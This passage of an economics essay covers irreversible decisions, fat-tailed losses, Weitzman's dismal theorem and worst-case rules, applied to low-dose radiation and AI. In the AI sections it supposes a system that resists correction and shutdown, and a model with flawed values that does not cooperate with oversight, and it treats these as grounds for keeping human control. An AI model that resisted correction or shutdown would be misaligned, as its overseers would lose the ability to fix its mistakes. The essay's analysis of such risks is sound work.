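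Other economists have found the overall effect hard to predict. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, describes the same tension. A government may want to emit less today in case the damage is permanent, but it may also want to invest less in pollution control in case the equipment proves unnecessary. Pindyck reports that, in an earlier model, Kolstad found that faster learning lowers optimal initial emissions if the policy has no sunk cost. If the cost is at least partly sunk, faster learning can either raise or lower them.

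The original proofs also assumed simple choices. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, explain that Arrow, Fisher and Henry proved the result for all-or-nothing decisions or for benefits that rise in a straight line. Later economists found exceptions when people can choose how much to build and each extra unit brings a different benefit. Narain and her colleagues argue that the original result still holds widely and that the real exceptions are probably unimportant in practice. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* identifies one such exception, for people who strongly prefer steady consumption over time. If they expect to learn something useful, their future looks brighter, so they may consume more today.

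Flexibility is not always desirable either. Sunstein compares some regulators to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast because he did not trust his later self to resist the Sirens. If companies will lobby for exemptions, or officials will give in to short-term pressure, a rule that is hard to relax may be better than one that keeps every option open. *Institutional Design for Environmental Acts* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2026) formalizes this idea for decision-makers with biased beliefs whose actions could push the environment past an unknown tipping point. Capping their early actions can make society better off, even though the cap prevents some worthwhile ones.

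### Radiation: permanent harm, revisable limits

A fatal cancer is irreversible for the person who has it, and nobody can undo a dose of radiation. Regulators can, however, lower a dose limit if they discover that they have set it too high. That will not help people whose cancers have already started, but it will limit further exposure.

The irreversible harm from a regulatory mistake therefore grows gradually. Suppose a regulator raises the public limit from 1 mSv a year to 2, and researchers discover twenty years later that the risk of fatal cancer is 10% per sievert, twice the official estimate. Someone who received the full extra dose every year will have accumulated an additional 20 mSv, which raises their risk by 0.2 percentage points. A lifetime of the extra dose would raise it by 0.7 points.

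Radiation can take decades to cause a cancer, so regulators have to expect slow feedback. This delay is a reason to loosen limits in steps and keep following workers' health. But because the harm has an upper bound, the delay cannot justify unlimited spending to reduce doses.

Similar precautions can also differ in how much option value they preserve. An operator can drop an extra inspection next year if it proves useless. Money spent on thick concrete can't be recovered, but adding the concrete after a reactor has started running may cost far more than including it in the original design. Permanently closing a working plant is close to irreversible. A regulator who takes irreversibility seriously would therefore be more willing to require a cheap inspection than a closure, and would look especially carefully at design choices that operators will have to live with for decades.

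### AI: released weights and human control

The clearest irreversible decision in AI is publishing a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can correct a flaw or withdraw the model. Once it publishes them, other people can copy the model, alter it and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall those copies even if it releases a better version.

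A developer that hosts a model first can still publish it later. In the two-period example, suppose publishing at once is the same as building now and is worth 7. Hosting the model earns only 8 in the first period, because outsiders cannot adapt it freely, but it lets the developer stop any harm for 10. If the model proves safe, the developer publishes it in the second period. Hosting first is then worth 8 + 9 − 1 = 16. Publishing at once is better only if the chance of harm is below about 1.8%.

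Supporters of open release can reasonably challenge these numbers. Published weights let independent researchers examine a model in detail and free users from dependence on one company, so hosting may give up more than 2. A company that promises to publish later may also decide to keep a profitable model to itself. If people can already download a model with the same dangerous abilities, the harm may happen whatever this developer does. Publishing is still irreversible, but holding the model back protects hardly anyone because the important irreversible decision was the earlier release. The argument for delay is therefore strongest for models with new abilities.

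Losing control of an AI system would be worse than losing control of a file. If a system could resist correction and shutdown, people could no longer act on what they had learned. The remedy that makes building now worth 18 in the table above would be unavailable, and the loss might be far greater than 120. The 99% figure matters because, if a catastrophe is large enough, a plan to build now and correct mistakes later needs a method of correction that almost never fails.

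Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has given a reason of this kind for preserving human oversight. In January 2026 it published a new constitution for Claude, a document it uses in training. When aims conflict, Anthropic wants Claude to generally put safety first, which means not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current phase of AI development. Its reason is that current models may be mistaken or have flawed values.

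This argument supports keeping mistakes reversible rather than waiting. In the two-period example, the ability to stop the harm raises the value of the best available choice from 9 to 18, so that ability is worth 9. If supervision reduced the technology's benefit by 2 in each period, building with supervision would still be worth 14. People can also give AI systems more freedom later if they keep control now, but they may be unable to regain control once they give it up.

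With oversight, people will sometimes overrule a system that was right. The argument for oversight also assumes that whoever is in charge will use their control well, which is doubtful if a government or company wants to use AI against other people. Instructing a model to accept oversight doesn't prove that training has produced a model that does. If correction depends on the model's cooperation, a model with flawed values might not cooperate when people need it to.

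People may find it hard to give up AI even when they can switch it off. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) gives the example of language models in secondary schools, which may be impossible to remove even after teachers find that they harm learning. The harm is diffuse, but it is irreversible because people and institutions have organised themselves around the technology, much as they had around Breyer's nearly finished projects.

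### If people learn about safety only by building

The case for waiting assumes that researchers can discover the danger while society waits. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning, as opposed to dependent learning, in which only development produces the information. An oil company, for example, has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough oil off the coast of California. They think independent learning is more common when the uncertainty is about environmental damage, because biologists can study a forest's medicinal plants without anyone cutting the forest down.

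If people can learn about the invented technology only by building it, waiting is worth 0 and building now is worth 7. But they may not have to build all of it. Suppose a pilot at 1% of full scale reveals whether the technology is safe, and does only 1% of the harm if it is not. The pilot earns 0.1, risks an expected loss of 0.12, and allows full-scale building in the second period if the technology is safe:

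**0.1 + 9 − 0.12 = 8.98**

That is almost as good as learning without any risk. But if a small trial can cause the whole disaster, the pilot earns 0.1 and risks the full 120, so it is worth 0.1 + 9 − 12 = −2.9, which is worse than never building. A trial of a hiring tool at one company resembles the safe pilot, since the harm is roughly proportional to the number of applicants. Publishing the weights of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon is more like the dangerous one, because a single copy may be enough to cause the full harm.

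Two economic models of AI reach opposite conclusions largely because they make different assumptions about learning. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger over time, regardless of how widely they use the technology. Each sector of the economy can switch to AI, but if a disaster reveals that the technology is harmful, some sectors may be unable to switch back. In their model, it is best to adopt AI slowly at first and speed up as people become more confident that it is safe. Private companies tend to move too fast because they bear only part of the damage.

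Their model also implies, surprisingly, that a faster-improving technology generally calls for slower adoption if the potential damage is large and grows with the technology's abilities. Rapid improvement makes a disaster worse, while a short delay takes away only a small part of the very large future benefits.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that people discover harms only through use, and that wider use makes discovery more likely. Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 10 per period, with a 30% chance that it also does damage of 30 per period. If people can reverse adoption, they should adopt AI everywhere at once. The expected gain is 10 − 9 = 1 in the first period and 70% × 10 = 7 in the second, since people would stop using AI if it proved harmful. The total is 8, ignoring discounting. Even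 if the chance of harm is 40%, the expected total is 4, because what people learn in the first period turns an expected loss of 2 into an expected gain of 6 in the second.

When adoption is irreversible, Gans's model favors partial adoption at first. With a 30% chance of harm, the best level in the first period is about 58%. Adoption at that level has a value of about 3 in the model, compared with 2 for full adoption and 1 for none. Partial adoption reveals some of the danger while leaving part of the economy free to avoid it. So even a planner who expects to learn by doing has reason to limit adoption at first if it can't be undone.

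Gans considers harms such as lost jobs, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity, and notes that worries about catastrophe mostly concern future, more general systems. His conclusion is persuasive for harms that appear quickly and leave people able to respond, but it does not apply to a disaster that becomes visible only when it is too late to stop.

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made a broader case for learning from mistakes. On 1 April 1979, four days after the accident at Three Mile Island began, he wrote a letter to *American Scientist*, *Trial Without Error* (1979), asking whether the accident had refuted his thesis that "No Risk is the Highest Risk of All". He thought it had not, because accidents are part of life. He developed the argument in his 1988 book *Searching for Safety*. As the essay *Carrying the Fire* recounts, he contrasted trial and error with "trial without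 error", the attempt to prevent damage before it happens.

Wildavsky objected to trial without error because fewer trials give people fewer mistakes to learn from. Suppressing a danger in one place may also move it to a place where people have less experience of it. He usually preferred resilience, the ability to recover from errors and come back stronger, to having a central authority try to predict every danger. The Three Mile Island accident offers some support for this view, since it pushed American regulators towards their numerical safety goals.

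But Wildavsky agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm rather than rely on trial and error. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) considered a society so fragile that the slightest error could spread and cause a catastrophe, and wrote that people there would need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. A single irreversible AI catastrophe would fall under this exception. The dispute between his followers and advocates of precaution is about which AI systems could cause one. Anyone who invokes the exception should have to explain why recovery would be impossible, because otherwise the exception could justify stopping almost any experiment.

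People who learn about a technology by using it must also interpret a record without disasters. Acemoglu and Lensman treat each year without a disaster as evidence of safety, but the strength of that evidence depends on how soon a dangerous technology would cause one. Suppose people initially think there is a 10% chance that a technology is dangerous. If a dangerous technology would take ten years on average to cause a disaster, ten years without one reduce that probability to about 4%. If it would take fifty years on average, the same ten years reduce it only to about 8%.

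The timing of past actions matters too. *Acting in the Darkness* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2026) studies a decision-maker who may already have passed a tipping point without noticing. It compares two histories with the same total pollution. Survival so far suggests that the tipping point still lies ahead if most of the pollution came long ago, but is very weak evidence of this if most of it came recently. By the same reasoning, years of safe experience with older AI systems are weak evidence that a much more capable one released last month is safe.

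## Fat-tailed losses and the limits of cost-benefit analysis

A clean safety record can mislead even if the technology never changes. When most of the expected harm comes from very rare, very large events, decades of experience will probably include none of them. Cost-benefit analysts weight each loss by its probability, so their results depend on how quickly losses become less likely as they get larger.

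### Thin and fat tails

The tail of a probability distribution covers its extreme outcomes. A tail is thin if probabilities shrink exponentially or faster as outcomes become more extreme, and fat if they shrink more slowly, often in inverse proportion to a power of the outcome's size.

Hurricane intensity has a thin tail and hurricane damage has a fat one, as Conte and Kelly (2021) explain in *Understanding the Improbable*. The most intense hurricane on record, Patricia in 2015, had a central air pressure only 1.1% below the previous record. But the bell curve that best fits American damage figures implies that only 1 storm in 100 should cost more than $31.1 billion, and three of the 71 most recent storms up to 2017 did.

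A simple family of accidents shows what this does to an average. Suppose that every accident kills at least one person, and that larger tolls become rarer according to this formula (which allows fractions of a death, to keep the arithmetic easy):

**chance of more than *x* deaths = 1 / *x*ᵃ, for *x* of at least 1**

A smaller *a* means a fatter tail. The chance of more than 100 deaths is 1 in 10,000 if *a* is 2, 1 in 100 if *a* is 1, and 1 in 10 if *a* is 0.5. No accident can kill more people than exist, so any toll above 8 billion counts as 8 billion. The average toll is then 1 plus the area under the curve between 1 and the cap:

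- ***a* = 2:** 2 − 1/cap
- ***a* = 1:** 1 + the natural logarithm of the cap
- ***a* = 0.5:** 2 × √cap − 1

| Cap on deaths | Average if *a* = 2 | Average if *a* = 1 | Average if *a* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 million | 2 | 19 | 17,900 |
| 8 billion | 2 | 24 | 179,000 |
| 10¹⁶ (Bostrom's figure for future lives) | 2 | 38 | 200 million |
| No cap | 2 | infinite | infinite |

With *a* = 2, the cap makes no practical difference. With *a* = 1, the average rises by only 2.3 each time the cap grows tenfold. With *a* = 0.5, it more than triples each time, so the choice of cap largely determines the average. Half of the 179,000 average in that case comes from accidents that reach the cap, although only about one accident in 89,000 does. Leaving those accidents out as too unlikely to matter would halve the estimate.

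All three tails are fat by the usual technical definitions, so calling a tail fat gives a regulator little information. Even when *a* is 2, the probability of a toll above 21 is 1 in 441, compared with 1 in 485 million for an exponential distribution with the same average. An analyst can still rely on the average when *a* is 2, but not when it is 0.5.

Ordinary experience would not reveal the problem. Even with *a* = 0.5, half of all accidents kill fewer than four people. In a record of 100 such accidents, the average death toll would typically be about 350, while the true average would be 179,000.

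### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman argues that ignorance can itself produce a fat tail. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he asks how much people today should give up to provide one extra, guaranteed unit of consumption about two centuries from now. That unit is worth more if future people are poor, so the answer depends on how likely they are to be desperately poor. He calls his result the dismal theorem.

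In Weitzman's model, consumption grows or shrinks by an uncertain percentage. Researchers have to estimate the spread of possible outcomes from a limited number of observations. For climate change, the spread reflects how strongly the planet amplifies the warming from greenhouse gases, and he treats each scientific study as roughly one observation.

If outcomes followed a bell curve and researchers knew its spread, the tail would be thin. Since they can only estimate the spread, they must allow for the true one being larger than their data suggest. Averaging over the possible spreads turns the bell curve into Student's *t* distribution, which has a fat tail. With ten observations and a standard starting assumption about the spread, an outcome five standard deviations below the average has a probability of about 1 in 3,700. Treating the estimated spread as exact would give 1 in 3.5 million.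 With more data, the two forecasts agree closely over a wider range of outcomes, but beyond that range the tail stays fat, however much data researchers collect.

Weitzman combines this forecast with a utility function, a formula for how well off people are at each level of consumption. His function falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. A common version is −1/*C*, where *C* is consumption. Halving consumption from 1 to 0.5 then lowers utility by one unit, a second halving lowers it by two more, and a third by another four. A small increase in consumption raises utility in proportion to 1/*C*², so the same increase becomes 100 times as valuable each time consumption falls to a tenth.

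The theorem follows from a race between shrinking probabilities and growing values. With ten observations, it goes roughly like this far out in the tail:

| Consumption falls to | Chance, compared with the row above | Value of an extra unit, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100 of today's level | – | – |
| 1/1,000 | 1/58 | 100 times |
| 1/10,000 | 1/18 | 100 times |
| 1/100,000 | 1/9 | 100 times |

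The value rises faster than the probability falls, so each row adds more to the expected value than the one before, and the total grows without limit. More observations delay the point at which this happens but do not prevent it.

Weitzman sets a floor under consumption, so he does not conclude that people should give up everything they have. The floor depends on the value that society places on avoiding its own destruction. If that value is 100 times current consumption, about the multiple that studies find for an individual life, the floor is 1% of today's consumption. If it is 1,000 times, the floor is 0.1%. Under his theorem, the amount that people should give up today rises without limit as this value does. Any finite value gives a finite amount, but the amount depends heavily on the value, and nobody knows the right one. Weitzman describes the result as a strong form of a "generalized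 precautionary principle" for dangers with no clear limit.

### Objections to the theorem

In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), William Nordhaus, an economist who built one of the standard models of climate policy, rejects the idea that ruin is infinitely bad. He gives the example of an asteroid that might hit the Earth and would cost $10 trillion to deflect. With a utility function like Weitzman's, society should pay to deflect it even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10^1,000,000. Nordhaus considers this unrealistic because societies tolerate tiny chances of ruin when removing them would be extremely expensive.

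Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, makes the same objection and shows what follows from it. He compares two forecasts of warming, both of which give about a 10% chance of at least 4.5°C. In the thin-tailed forecast the chance of at least 10°C is 0.7%, and in the fat-tailed one it is 4%. He assumes that warming of *T* degrees cuts consumption to 1/(1 + *T*), so 10°C would destroy 91% of it. He then lets the value of an extra unit rise with temperature only up to a chosen point. His formulas give these expected values, where 1 is the value without warming:

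| Temperature at which the value stops rising | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 6°C | 11.2 | 9.0 |
| 10°C | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 20°C | 13.0 | 20.8 |
| 50°C | 13.0 | 39.3 |
| Never | 13.0 | infinite |

With a low cap on warming, the thin tail justifies more spending than the fat tail, because the thin tail makes moderate warming of two or three degrees more likely. A fat tail is therefore not always a reason for greater caution. But the table also supports Weitzman, because raising the cap from 6°C to 50°C more than quadruples the spending justified under the fat tail and hardly changes it under the thin tail.

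That sensitivity was Weitzman's main reply to his critics. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), which answers an earlier version of Nordhaus's objections, Weitzman points out that anyone can remove the infinity by adding a cap. The result is then a large finite number that depends on the cap, and nobody knows how to choose the cap.

The economist Simon Dietz estimated the damage from climate change with catastrophic risk included, limiting the possible loss to 99% of consumption. Frank (2017) reports in *Ethics of the scientist qua policy advisor* that Dietz found average damage of $224 or $378 per tonne of carbon dioxide if governments stabilised greenhouse gases, depending on the discount rate and how quickly extra consumption loses value. A US government working group had used the same model with higher discount rates and got about $43. Weitzman had suggested that catastrophic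 risk might make the older disputes about discounting and the value of extra consumption irrelevant. It raised Dietz's estimate a great deal, but those choices still affected the result.

In *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, Millner (2013) concludes that only the objection to the utility function holds up. He proposes a function with a floor, so that even zero consumption is only finitely bad, and one parameter sets how bad it is. Raising that parameter from 0.001 to 1 changes the value of a future unit of consumption by a factor of about 100 million, though raising it further has little effect. Choosing the parameter is an ethical decision about how much a catastrophe matters and can't be derived mathematically.

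Millner also cites a proof that, with such a floor, sufficiently improbable events never change which of two policies is better. But the larger the possible loss, the more improbable it must be before a regulator can ignore it. If the worst outcome is eight billion deaths, a policy that removes a 1-in-8-million chance of it prevents 1,000 expected deaths. A regulator could ignore that chance only if the rival policy were expected to save more than 1,000 additional lives in other ways.

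Asking people for their views may not settle the floor either. Millner gives an example in which every person regards ruin as finitely bad, but the total for society is infinite because a tiny minority is extremely averse to risk. The example assumes no limit to how risk-averse people can be, so it shows a difficulty with adding up preferences rather than a likely result.

Another objection is that the tail of real disasters may not be fat enough for the theorem to apply. Nordhaus examined falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. For falls of at least 15%, the tail exponent was about 4.2, where a higher exponent means a thinner tail. He calculates that even with an exponent of 3, the theorem would hold only if people were about twice as averse to risk as the utility function −1/*C* implies. But for falls of more than 70%, the exponent was only about 2.4, with a wide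 margin of error, and the most extreme observations all came from Liberia. These were also national disasters that left the rest of the world working, so they are weak evidence about a collapse that leaves nobody outside to send help.

Weitzman argues that uncertainty about the tail favors caution. Even if a policymaker thinks the fat-tailed and thin-tailed forecasts are equally likely to be right, the sensible policy is closer to the one suited to the fat-tailed forecast, because wrongly assuming a thin tail would have much worse consequences than wrongly assuming a fat one. He compares the policymaker to a homeowner who should not flip a coin when two advisers disagree about whether the house needs fire insurance.

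Nordhaus's most practical objection is that the theorem leaves out policy. Preventing a disaster may be enormously valuable, but if no available measure would prevent it, the disaster should not affect what a government does. Other economists have shown that even when the first unit of protection is infinitely valuable, the best total amount to spend on protection can be well short of everything people have. Millner accepts this for a government that can transfer consumption to the future with certainty, but he shows that the analysis can again produce an infinite value if every policy leaves some fat-tailed risk of ruin.

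Dethier argues in *Methodologies of Uncertainty* that Weitzman and Nordhaus disagree less about evidence than about which possibilities an adviser should count. Both accept that nobody can give a precise probability for the collapse of civilisation. Nordhaus leaves such outcomes out of his main calculations until someone can, while Weitzman includes them because leaving them out amounts to setting their probability at zero. On this reading, more climate data would not end the dispute, and the same dispute would arise over any other catastrophe that has never happened.

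### Why low-dose radiation does not fit

Weitzman exempts risks that can affect only a small part of what a society has, because their possible damage is limited. Routine radiation is a clear example, since regulators cap the dose and health studies limit how steep the LNT slope can be. The upper end of the INWORKS confidence interval converts, very roughly, to 15% added risk per sievert, three times the official 5%.

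Even a far steeper slope would not let the tail take over. In the earlier example, a million people each receive 0.1 mSv and LNT predicts five deaths. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the true slope is 100% per sievert, twenty times the official figure. That would mean 100 deaths, and the expected number would be:

**(99% × 5) + (1% × 100) ≈ 6**

An extreme error about the science therefore adds one expected death. If the outcome were eight billion deaths instead of 100, it would add 80 million expected deaths.

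The cancers also average out, because they are largely independent of one another. An error in the slope would not average out, since it affects everyone at once, but the harm it could do is limited too. The theorem requires a possible loss of the whole world's consumption, and even a major reactor accident, which has a longer tail than routine doses, could not cause that.

### Whether AI fits the theorem

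AI resembles climate change in that some people fear it could cause a global collapse, and nobody has data on such an event. Weitzman lists "runaway computer systems" among about half a dozen possible catastrophes comparable to extreme warming, and Nordhaus mentions "robotic enslavement" as a reason to keep watching for tail risks. Weitzman thought climate change was more worrying than the other catastrophes on his list, but he gave arguments only for ranking it above genetically modified crops and asteroids, and he admitted that his ranking might be little more than intuition.

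If regulators count deaths, the expected loss is finite, because extinction limits the loss to about eight billion people, or to a much larger but still finite number if future generations count. The expected loss is still sensitive to that limit. How sensitive it is depends on the probability distribution of losses, which for AI may differ from the one Weitzman described.

With a smooth tail, disasters come in every size, and analysts can use the small ones to estimate how likely the large ones are. If a tenth of accidents kill more than 100 people and a hundredth kill more than 10,000, an analyst can infer that *a* is about 0.5 and extend the curve to larger accidents. Kasirzadeh's accumulative route to catastrophe could produce a tail like this. If each disruption sets off one more on average, and the number varies by chance, the sizes of the resulting cascades have a tail with *a* = 0.5.

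The decisive route looks more like a single lump of probability, since people either lose control of a superintelligent system for good or they don't. Suppose that ordinary AI accidents follow the curve with *a* = 2, but that each also has a separate one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. The average death toll is then about 8,002 per accident, of which 8,000 comes from the chance of killing everyone. There is a 99.9% chance that a record of 1,000 accidents includes no such catastrophe, and the recorded losses then point to an average of 2.

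In Weitzman's mechanism, uncertainty about a spread fattens the tail. The mechanism adds nothing in such a case, because uncertainty about the probability of a single event averages out to another probability. If a regulator gives equal weight to one expert who puts the chance of extinction at 1 in 1,000 and another who puts it at 1 in a million, the combined chance is about 1 in 2,000. That is still an ordinary probability, even though nearly all of it comes from the more worried expert's estimate, as in the fire insurance example.

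A lump doesn't need a fat tail to justify enormous spending. Millner notes that with a utility function like Weitzman's and no floor, any chance of zero consumption, however small, makes the expected loss infinite. With a floor, the function −1/*C* gives a simple formula for the share of its consumption that society should be willing to give up to remove the risk. Here *p* is the chance of catastrophe and *V* is the value of avoiding it, as a multiple of current consumption:

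**share = *pV* / (1 + *pV*)**

| Value of avoiding catastrophe (*V*) | Share if *p* is 1 in 200 | Share if *p* is 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 83% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 1% |

The 83% figure is Weitzman's, but the rest of the table shows that it means little by itself. Multiplying *V* by ten has the same effect as multiplying *p* by ten, so two people who agree about how bad extinction would be can still reach opposite conclusions about policy if they disagree about *p*. Scientists can at least use ice cores and physical models to argue about *p* for climate change, but the methods for estimating it for AI are much less developed.

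The formula also gives the value of removing the risk completely, which no realistic AI rule would do. A rule that lowers *p* from 1 in 200 to 1 in 250 is worth much less, and one that only moves the dangerous work to another country may be worth nothing. Dethier adds that preventing one catastrophe is probably less valuable if another is likely to happen anyway. If there were a 50% chance that a nuclear war would end civilisation first, preventing an AI catastrophe would be worth roughly half as much.

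### Cost-benefit analysis with written reasons

*Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) argues that regulators should keep using cost-benefit analysis rather than adopt a precautionary rule, even when both the cap and the probability are so uncertain. The essay, published by the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, covers risks that could kill at least tens of millions of people, including those from AI. It proposes amending Circular A-4, the White House's guide for agencies analysing new regulations. Agencies would estimate the costs and benefits of reducing such risks in numbers, and would also have to defend the policy in words.

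Phillips-Robins argues that officials cannot avoid assigning probabilities to unprecedented events, because every choice, including doing nothing, is a bet. This is a reply to defenders of precaution, who often say that nobody can assign such probabilities. People who insist that nobody can know the chance of a terrorist attack on the New York subway tomorrow must still think it is very small if they take the train.

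This reply is weaker than it looks. The commuter's choice shows only that the probability is below some level. Similarly, an official who declines to restrict an AI model shows only that the restriction's expected benefit seemed smaller than its cost. Phillips-Robins is right that refusing to use numbers does not remove the bet, but an explicit number may still be inaccurate. Writing it down at least lets other people challenge it.

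His case against the precautionary principle is stronger. He imagines a heart drug that would probably save thousands of lives but has a 0.001% chance of a serious defect that the trials missed. A regulator who cared only about avoiding the worst outcome would reject it. The principle can also support both banning AI, because it might destroy humanity, and allowing it, because it might cure terrible diseases. Defenders can limit the principle to sufficiently plausible threats, but they need probabilities to set the threshold. Phillips-Robins thinks that an agency with probabilities might as well weigh costs and benefits.

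He does not completely trust the resulting numbers, partly because of fat tails. Richard Posner's estimates show how much the cap affects the dollar value. Posner's minimum estimate for the cost of extinction, which the essay cites, is $600 trillion, while his calculation for the year 2100 gave $336 quadrillion. Removing a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is therefore worth $600 million or $336 billion, depending on which figure an agency uses.

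The essay's other concern, which Bostrom's figures also raise, is that tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes can override everything else. Philosophers call this fanaticism. Posner gave the example of particle accelerators, which some scientists thought had a tiny chance of destroying the Earth. If such small chances override everything else, merely suggesting that an experiment could end the world might be enough to stop it.

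Phillips-Robins thinks agencies can usually escape this by being more sceptical of larger claims. A simple calculation, which is not his, shows how. Suppose past experience suggests that programmes of a certain kind save about zero lives on average, with a standard deviation of 10. An advocate claims that a new one will save *X* lives, and the margin of error is as large as the claim. If both uncertainties follow bell curves, a statistician who combines them should expect the programme to save this many:

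***X* × 100 / (100 + *X*²)**

A claim that the programme will save 10 lives leads to an estimate of 5, a claim of 100 to about 1, and a claim of 1,000 to 0.1. Beyond a certain point, a larger claim lowers the estimate.

The calculation depends on the assumption that the effects of past programmes have a thin tail. If a few programmes had effects thousands of times larger than the rest, an enormous claim would be much more believable and the estimate would not shrink so fast. Weitzman argued that people seldom know enough about extreme outcomes to assume a thin tail. Such scepticism about enormous claims is therefore reasonable when an agency has a long record of similar projects, but harder to justify for the first rules on a technology with no close precedent.

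The decision then depends largely on the written reasons. For a rule on advanced AI, an agency would have to explain how a system could cause a catastrophe, why existing safeguards might fail and how the rule would help. Critics can examine each of those steps even when they cannot check a probability of 1 in 10,000. But the essay does not specify how good the reasons must be, or what an agency should do when they conflict with the numbers. Officials could also write a plausible story for almost any policy they already favoured.

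## Worst-case rules for risks without known probabilities

Phillips-Robins wants agencies to write down a probability, however rough, for every catastrophe they regulate. Others think that for some dangers any such number would be made up, and that regulators should compare worst outcomes instead of averages.

Economists use the term Knightian uncertainty for situations in which people can name the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. The term comes from Frank Knight, who distinguished such uncertainty from measurable risk in 1921. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, gives the example of an urn that holds 250 balls. A player wins $1,000 for drawing a blue ball and loses $1,000 for drawing a green one, but does not know how many of each the urn holds. Sunstein thinks the chance that AI will cause horrific harm within 50 years is just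 as unknown, and asks on what basis anyone could choose between 10% and 60%.

Regulators can often estimate the range of a rule's benefits. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie between $150 million and $5 billion, a regulator can adopt it without knowing any probabilities. This method doesn't work when the possible harm ranges from nothing to extinction.

Another shortcut is to treat every outcome as equally likely, but the probabilities then depend on how the regulator divides up the outcomes. If the only two outcomes are "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", each gets 50%. If the regulator splits "no catastrophe" into large benefits and small benefits, the probability of catastrophe drops to a third, although the technology is the same.

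### Maximin and Gardiner's principle

Under maximin, a regulator looks at the worst outcome of each option and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher John Rawls used the rule in his theory of justice, in which people choose principles for their society without knowing what place they will have in it. He considered it unsuitable for most decisions. As Sunstein recounts, Rawls thought it worked best when three conditions held together:

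- Nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes.
- The chooser cares little about gaining more than the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The other options could lead to outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept.

In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner argued for a precautionary principle under which society should act to avoid the worst case when all three of these conditions hold. He illustrates it with a choice between two options. Option A either pays $100 or gets you shot, and option B either pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, B looks like the sensible choice.

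Knowing the odds could reverse that choice. If the chance of being shot were 1 in 10 million, avoiding it would be worth only 90 cents at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's $9 million value of life, and A would be the better option. Rawls's second condition, that the chooser cares little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, also matters. If A paid $10 million instead of $100, someone following maximin would still choose B, because only the worst outcomes count. Gardiner's principle would no longer apply, because most people care a lot about $10 million.

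Gardiner also requires that the threat be realistic, so that nobody can stop a project by inventing a disaster. Sunstein points out that calling a threat unrealistic is already a rough judgement of its probability. The principle therefore suits people who can dismiss fanciful dangers but can't estimate the probability of serious ones. This range of knowledge is narrow but common. For example, a biologist may be sure that a new yoghurt will not cause a pandemic, but unable to say whether an altered virus has a 1 in 100 or a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing one.

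Low-dose radiation does not meet Rawls's conditions. Studies of workers and bomb survivors limit how steeply risk can rise with dose, and the worst case is a modest rise in cancer. A catastrophe caused by AI plausibly meets the first and third conditions. The second is harder to meet, because many people care a great deal about the benefits AI might bring. Gardiner faced a similar problem with climate change, one of his own examples, and argued that the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions. Sunstein replies that eliminating the worst case would mean far higher energy prices, with more unemployment and poverty.

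### Elster on nuclear power

The social theorist Jon Elster applied worst-case reasoning to nuclear power in 1983. He held that when two options have the same best outcome and nobody knows the odds, it is rational to act as if the worst will happen. He did not think a regulator could make up for the missing odds by asking experts for their best guess. He wrote that a political scientist could give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but that nobody would act on it.

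Sunstein admires the analysis but thinks its application to nuclear power has aged badly. Elster dismissed sun, wind and water as "interesting side options", and Sunstein asks what unstated probability Elster was assuming.

The example also shows that the result of applying maximin depends on the alternatives, so a regulator must compare the worst case of the technology under review with the worst case of each alternative. The rule counts against reactors if the alternative is an energy source with no disastrous worst case, but it could favour them if the real alternative is coal, whose worst case includes extreme climate change.

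### Sunstein's principle and his warnings

Sunstein has long rejected the strong precautionary principle. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, calls it "literally paralyzing", because regulating and failing to regulate can both create risks. Three years later he proposed a narrower rule to sit beside his principle for irreversible harm. Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, argues that regulators should guard against the worst case whenever a catastrophe is possible. He gives three reasons:

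- People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of truly catastrophic losses.
- Politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits in the distant future.
- Some dangers involve uncertainty rather than measurable risk.

Only the last reason requires more than ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Calculating expected losses honestly would correct the first mistake, and a politician who delays too long is acting against such a calculation. So even people who reject worst-case rules should be able to accept much of Sunstein's principle.

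In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, another of his 2006 articles, he already warned that removing the worst case can sometimes create more serious problems. In 2024 he wrote that maximin goes wrong when the precaution is very costly or risky, when it gives up very large benefits, and when it creates uncertain dangers of its own.

He illustrates the first two with examples. Suppose a new technology could earn a country up to $2 billion a year or cost it $10 million, and nobody knows the odds. Under maximin the country should ban it, though it could easily absorb the loss. Or suppose a society faces 20 hazards that might be catastrophic, with unknown probabilities, and 20 others that would be extremely bad, some with a 90% chance of happening. If it follows maximin, it may spend everything on the first group and have nothing left for the second.

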